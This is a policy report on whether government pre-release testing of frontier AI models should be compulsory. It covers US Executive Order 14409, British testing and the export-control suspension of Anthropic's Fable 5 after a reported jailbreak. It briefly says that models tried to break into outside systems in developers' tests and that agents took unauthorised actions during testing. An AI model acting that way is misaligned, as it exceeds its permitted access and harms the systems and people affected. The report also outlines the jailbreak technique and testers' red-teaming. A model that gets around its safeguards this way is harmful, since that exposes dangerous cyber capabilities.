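# Should government testing of AI models before release be mandatory, and able to delay release?

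## What is being proposed, and how does it differ from current practice?

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its developer releases it. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Since 2023, a few governments, mainly those of the US and UK, have also tested some of the most capable models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Some lawmakers, researchers and campaigners now want the law to require developers to give governments access for testing. Some also want the state to be able to delay or block a release if testers find something dangerous. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has not passed a law that does either.

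### Models and testers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise case law and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list its uses in advance, and a tester has to search for the harmful ones. Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models define them by the computing power used in training, by how much the developer spends, or by what the model can do in tests. A capability threshold comes closest to what regulators care about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the testing rules apply to it.

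Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Many leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards after release. A developer who publishes the weights for anyone to download can do neither, because nobody can recall the copies. A power to stop the release of a downloadable model is therefore useful mainly before the weights are published.

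In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gets access to models through agreements with companies. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, that NIST arranged to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. Those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results and did not cover the other frontier companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluations led by CAISI, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government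 founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models by agreement with developers.

Testers with early access give the model tasks that could help someone cause harm. They might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it, or to help a novice past the laboratory steps where attempts to grow a pathogen usually fail. They compare the results with those of older models to learn what the new one adds. They also attack the safeguards, rephrasing and disguising forbidden requests until the model complies or they run out of ideas. Some developers supply a version with the safeguards removed, which shows what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed. The testers then report to the developer. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer alone decides what to fix and when to release.

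### Five degrees of compulsion

"Mandatory" testing could mean several different rules. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027, and government testers would find, if they tested it, that it can break into an electricity company's control systems.

| Degree | Rule | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer chooses whether to admit testers. | The developer may refuse the testers, and may release on 1 March in any case. |
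| Mandatory access | The developer must give testers the model before release, but keeps control of the date. | Testers get the model on 27 February, report the danger, and watch the developer release it on 1 March. |
| Mandatory access with a hold period | The developer must give access and then wait for a fixed time. | Testers get the model on 27 February; under a 30-day hold the developer may release it on 29 March. |
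| Release authority | The government may forbid, suspend or reverse a release on a finding of danger. | An official or a judge reads the findings and orders the developer to keep the model back until it fixes the problem. |
| Licensing | The developer may not release until the government approves. | 1 March passes without a release, because the agency has not yet answered the application. |

A hold period and a licensing system differ largely in what happens when the government does not act. If a hold period ends without a decision, the developer may release the model, a rule that lawyers call deemed approval. Under licensing, the model stays off the market until officials approve it. The burden of proof usually differs too. A government that wants to use release authority has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas a licence applicant has to show that it is safe enough, as a drug company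 does for a new medicine. Among existing AI rules, China's may be the closest to licensing. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* cites China's 2023 requirement that companies file their generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration. This requirement amounts to licensing only if the regulator can reject a filing and stop the service from launching.

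A legislature can adopt compulsory access or the power to delay release without the other, although the table makes them look like successive steps. Compulsory access gives the state information, a hold gives it time, and release authority gives it control. A law could require developers to open every frontier model to CAISI and still leave the release date entirely to them. It could also let officials suspend a dangerous model without giving them any right to test it first. Something close to this second case has already happened. By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted, the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, although no statute gave the government a general right to test such models before release. Someone who thinks officials should see the models may still doubt that they should decide when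 the public gets them. Much of the public argument conflates the two questions, so an objection to licensing is mistaken for an objection to testing.

### Executive Order 14409

The closest thing the United States has to a national policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order was milder than some in the administration had contemplated. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that officials cut the review window from 90 days to 30, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. Later accounts have been imprecise about several details of the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

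In section 3(a), Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals-intelligence agency within the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that was strong in virology but unable to hack. Developers can't tell from public documents whether a model is covered. They have to ask, which section 3(b)(i) allows them to do while the model is still under development.

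Under section 3(b)(ii), developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to give those models to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations, such as perhaps a bank or an electricity company, that receive a model before the public does. Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and officials choose them together, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind. Press accounts often place the 30 days before public release instead. Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, described early access for 30 days "prior to publication", and CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described previews before models "are released to the public".

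Under the order's wording, the government gets access first, then the developer's partners, then the public, but no clause fixes the gap between partner and public release. If a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 September and its partners the same model on 1 October, the public might get it on 2 October or in late December. The government's access period is counted back from the partner release, so a developer that plans no partner stage has no date to count from. The phrase "up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. Summaries that refer to a 30-day window, as the Congressional Research Service's does, can obscure this. The period covers only access, and the order contains no penalty for a developer that changes its plans and releases early. In the table's terms, this is voluntary access, with no duty to admit testers and no hold on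 release.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not bind Congress, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Collin Hogue-Spears, a director at the software-security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress, because existing national-security statutes offer no obvious basis for compelling a company to submit a model. That is a vendor's interpretation, and no court has ruled on it. The suspension imposed on Anthropic suggests that the administration may have broader powers to stop a model than to inspect one.

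The order also gives agencies other than CAISI the lead on new testing. CAISI leads the evaluations under the company agreements, but Trump assigned the new framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, which are to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The agencies must fund the work from existing appropriations. The order promises developers who take part "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, but under section 5(c) they cannot enforce that promise in court.

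### The unpublished framework

The order left the working rules to a voluntary framework, which agencies had to design within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the framework was complete and that industry partners would attend a meeting about it the next day, but did not describe its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. On 10 September it was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

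Outsiders therefore know the order's outline, but not how testers get access, how long they usually take, what happens when they find something, or what the NSA's threshold is. Any government would keep some of this secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability partly shows people how to pass it. But the secrecy has been uneven. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies got a preview while open-source developers were largely left out.

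On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and its co-signers ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might withhold some portions for national security, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies could give those companies a market advantage and invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. They also wrote that early access brings a power "to deny or restrict access for the general public". Nothing in the order grants such a power, and section 3(c) suggests the opposite. But the coalition is plainly right on the narrower point that nobody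 outside can check whether the framework keeps to the order while it is secret.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies' commitments, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fill two pages including the signatures.

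*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the accord. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also keep models from breaking into outside systems, a problem that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed from their own tests. A separate internal team checks that the controls work, followed by an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find.

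In Mascellino's account, no government agency receives the model or the audit, the companies don't have to give notice before a release, and nobody outside the company can delay one. The companies promised more than the order asks in one respect, since the accord covers biological and chemical dangers and begins at training. But the findings go to the company's own directors, and the government learns of them only if the company chooses to share them. The accord also does not replace the testing agreements. Microsoft has agreed to CAISI testing but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but do not appear in the agreements with NIST and CAISI described above.

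Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed this path towards self-regulation as in many ways a positive step, but said questions remained. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection is hard to answer because the accord's reported terms require an independent auditor but set no standard that a model must meet before release.

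### Where the law stands

As of December 2026, a developer in the United States can train and release a frontier model without showing it to any federal tester, and no federal statute requires the developer to wait. Officials who want to stop a model have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The voluntary arrangements are also easy to undo. A company can leave its agreement, and a president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. Several bills before Congress would replace some of these arrangements with legal duties, but control of Congress changes in January 2027, after the November midterm elections, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

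## Does voluntary access leave gaps that only a legal duty would close?

The case for a legal duty starts from the fact that, under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can lawfully refuse testers, admit them late, restrict what they may examine, or stop cooperating. It is less clear how often developers do these things, and whether a statute would have prevented the known cases.

### The known cases

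People have argued about what developers owe the testers since testing began. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release, but nobody published its details. Critics later accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their word to the UK's AI Security Institute, though the summit's plan seems to contain no promise by any named company to submit future models. The institute itself sounded content in a May 2024 update, which described "real engagement from the leading companies" and reported that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. Without a written promise, neither side could show whether a company had broken its word, and a statute would at least settle what developers owe.

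The clearest refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the model to the British institute for testing. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

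On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American officials had examined them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model, which may also explain the Mythos 5.1 case. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

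On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access. In an interview quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), Narayan was asked whether the arrangement would last. He replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

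This episode shows that access can disappear within weeks, but it doesn't clearly support a legal duty. The obstacle was reportedly a request from the companies' own government. A British statute would have conflicted with that request, so the companies would have had to defy one of the two governments or launch later in Britain. An American statute would have guaranteed access for American testers, who already had it.

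Clear cases of a developer narrowing a government's tests are harder to find. In the nearest recent example, Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, then removed parts of the resulting report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions, and on 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to supply the missing material. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. A statute could let officials see such material in confidence. However, government testers have sometimes obtained a great deal without a statute. The AI Security Institute has credited Anthropic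 and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

The US government has also narrowed what it tests. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a White House meeting on 4 August at which more than ten companies reviewed the new framework. Trump's advisers told them that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they have been downloaded. A legislature could also choose to exclude these models from mandatory testing.

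### The gaps in the American framework

In a 9 July briefing, the Congressional Research Service warned that the framework under Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It added that the order does not make clear who should do the technical work or with what resources. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so these were warnings about its design.

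A legal duty alone would close only the first of those gaps. Congress could just as easily write narrow criteria or a short review into a statute, and would probably take longer than a president to correct the mistake.

Even the first gap may be smaller than the word "voluntary" suggests. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves, and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the result was "soft compliance", in which a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House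 decides that its model threatens national security.

If Ji is right, the American system lacks rules more than it lacks access. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators complained about the White House's shifting ad hoc directives and asked for a transparent framework in law. Such a law would restrain officials as well as developers, which gives companies a reason to want one.

### The release race

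Competition could lead developers to skip tests they think are worthwhile. In a study of how AI developers protect their systems, RAND found that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation. It also warned that strict rules could hurt small firms and innovation. A simple game shows how this pressure would affect testing.

Suppose developers A and B are about to release rival models, and each will earn 6 if they release at the same time. Testing costs a firm 1 and delays its release by a month. If only one firm tests, the other reaches the market first and takes 3 of the testing firm's earnings. Each untested model also costs each firm 2 on average, because an accident with either model would frighten customers away from the whole industry. These numbers are invented, but they produce a prisoner's dilemma.

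| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 7 |
| **A skips** | A earns 7, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Suppose two AI firms, A and B, each choose whether to test a model before release. If B tests, A earns 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A earns nothing by testing and 2 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve it, because either firm still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

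Now suppose the law requires testing, and a firm that skips it can expect to lose 3 in fines, after allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. Skipping now earns a firm 4 if its rival tests and −1 if its rival skips. Testing earns 5 and 0 in the same two cases, so both firms test and neither pays a fine. Any expected fine above 2 would have the same effect. Firms in this position should want the law themselves, provided it binds their rivals. If B is beyond the law's reach and skips testing, A gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get without the law.

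Let *c* be the cost of testing, *s* the earnings a firm loses to a faster rival, and *h* the harm that each untested model does to each firm. A firm gains by skipping the test when *s* + *c* is greater than *h*, and both firms are better off if both test than if both skip when 2*h* is greater than *c*. The dilemma therefore exists only when *h* is between *c*/2 and *s* + *c*, which here means between 0.5 and 4. If *h* is above that range, each firm tests out of self-interest, and if it is below, both are content to skip.

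Customers can also remove the dilemma. If banks and government buyers pay a premium worth 3 for a tested model, a firm earns 8 by testing and 7 by skipping when its rival tests, and 3 by testing and 2 by skipping when its rival skips. Both firms then test without a law. Testing alongside the developer's own final checks would have a similar effect. It would delay nothing, so *s* would fall to zero and skipping would save only the cost of the test.

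Repetition also helps sustain cooperation, since the same developers release new models every few months. Suppose each firm tests until the other skips testing, then never tests again. A firm that skips first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. Cooperation can last if each firm values the next release at least 40% as much as the present one. But each firm has to know whether the other tested, and confidential agreements make that difficult.

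The history of testing fits these exceptions at least as well as it fits a simple race to market. Leading developers have often let government testers in when they could have refused. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has chosen to hold back its next model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company's safety and security work is unsatisfactory in January. The White House's request also explains the September refusals better than a rush to market does. The race could still become fierce if one developer thought a month's lead would decide the market, but so far it is more a plausible danger than a documented cause of skipped government tests.

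A stronger argument for a duty is that untested models can harm people the table leaves out. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on patients rather than on A or B. Even without a race, both firms could be content to skip testing while imposing a serious risk on everyone else.

### What voluntary testing has achieved

Within about six months of the Bletchley summit, a British government body was testing a frontier model before deployment. Legislation would almost certainly have taken longer. Narayan told Parliament that by July 2026 the institute was receiving recent core models early from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the United States, the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also extended government testing without a vote in Congress.

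Flexibility matters too, because test methods are immature. The AI Security Institute has called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" and says it routinely revises its methods. A law drafted in 2024 might have prescribed tests for models that answer questions. By July 2026 the institute was testing agents with internet access, some of which took unauthorised actions during the tests. eWeek points out that a statute would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also the agent that runs on it, including the agent's tools and passwords.

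Careful drafting addresses much of this objection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law that leaves thresholds, access and test measures to competent authorities, which can change them faster than a legislature can. It also argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would risk its standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament could require access without prescribing any tests, though this would not settle whether developers would remain as candid with the testers.

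The case for voluntary testing is weaker on participation. A voluntary system can include most leading developers and still miss one that refuses, and a newcomer with a dangerous model may have no relationship with the testers. A legal duty would matter most for these companies, and the good behaviour of Google DeepMind or OpenAI is weak evidence of how they would act.

### The letter to the Senate

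On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the leaders of the US Senate to replace voluntary commitments with binding rules. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblower accounts. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set enforceable safety standards. They also called for mandatory independent evaluations before deployment, including within the developer's own business, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

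The letter argues that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", but it cites no case in which a developer turned government testers away. It does not ask for licensing or a hold period, or say that a government body must do the testing, so an accredited private auditor might satisfy it. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute did not sign, although they had joined ARI's letter a week earlier asking Trump to publish the testing framework. Some free-market groups evidently support openness about testing but not compulsion.

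The Senate was not close to acting. The day before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had settled on a plan. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, welcomed the administration's informal testing and wanted to "firm it up". His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme.

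### Britain's promise to legislate

Britain's Labour Party has been promising a law for more than two years. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said a Labour government would use a statutory code to make AI companies share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, made a similar commitment. The government later told a Commons committee that it would shortly consult on legislation and give the institute a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But ministers described this footing as a way to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with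 developers.

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include the promised bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In October, the government had still not introduced it, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) did not rule out a bill, saying the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

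The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of power to halt their deployment. The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

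On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for independent evaluation of AI models to be required before commercial release, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasoned that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a British law could do little to restrain them and might cut off Britain's access to the technology it needs for its own defence.

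Reynolds has identified a real weakness in a purely British duty. Its main sanction would be to keep a model out of the British market, and a large developer might accept that loss for a few months. But Reynolds assumes that developers would rather leave Britain than admit testers, and several developers already admit them. The argument is also stronger against a power to block releases than against a duty to give access. The government prefers to seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, including a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing British protections before those negotiations finish.

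## What can the US government already compel, and what limits would a new law face?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took a frontier model off the market without needing a new law. It used export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards diverted certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defending software. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had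 access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release date and that the government had not objected.

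On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about its researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat they did not describe. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic's customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

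Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave no details of the evidence in the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

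The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the technique let users of the consumer product reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

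After two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

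Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have extracted, which a cautious official would want to know. The government has published no analysis of its own. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true only if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

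Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He also reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

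Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to powerful models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The export order therefore helped secure pre-deployment access that no statute required. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409.

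### How export law reached a hosted model

The legal argument for the June order starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether an item needs a licence for a given destination. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending these controls to some model weights, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. Lutnick therefore had no existing list entry to apply to Fable 5.

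Other export rules depend on who might use an item, even if it is not on the list. Under one of these, section 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the item. BIS does this in a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler said that the letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

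According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick based the letter on section 744.22(b) and on a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and notice procedures attached to the interim-controls provision.

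The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an engineer there who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence in the US, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule covers a "release" of technology or source code, so whether it applied to Fable 5's users depends on what a person receives when using a model.

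Model weights fit the rule well because, as Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect its foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers it needed to fix the flaw.

Remote use fits export controls much less well, because the user sends a prompt and receives only an answer. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls when no technology or source code changed hands. Under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The essay compares a model with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object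 code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it.

The government could reply that remote use gradually transfers some of a model's capability through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Or it could argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any class of answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build or use. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on more practical grounds, arguing that if officials think a dangerous capability is about to spread, the cautious course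 is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a sensible policy, but it does not make remote use an export. Under the current rules, Commerce probably had a sound claim over the weights, but its claim over ordinary use was poor.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a future challenger would have to show that Commerce had gone beyond the statute altogether or had violated the Constitution. The challenger's most helpful precedent may be *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a federal appeals court held that the government could not force a company to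 sell its wind farms on national-security grounds without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the order arrived.

The *Remote Access Security Act* would close the gap on remote use by letting Commerce control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts. Critics of the June order cite the bill as a sign that Commerce doesn't already have this power, but courts give limited weight to bills that Congress has not enacted.

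In November 2026, BIS restricted remote use of chips without waiting for the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre may now need a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS attached the requirement to the physical chips, over which it has clear authority. It cannot easily attach a similar requirement to a model running on an American company's servers in the United States.

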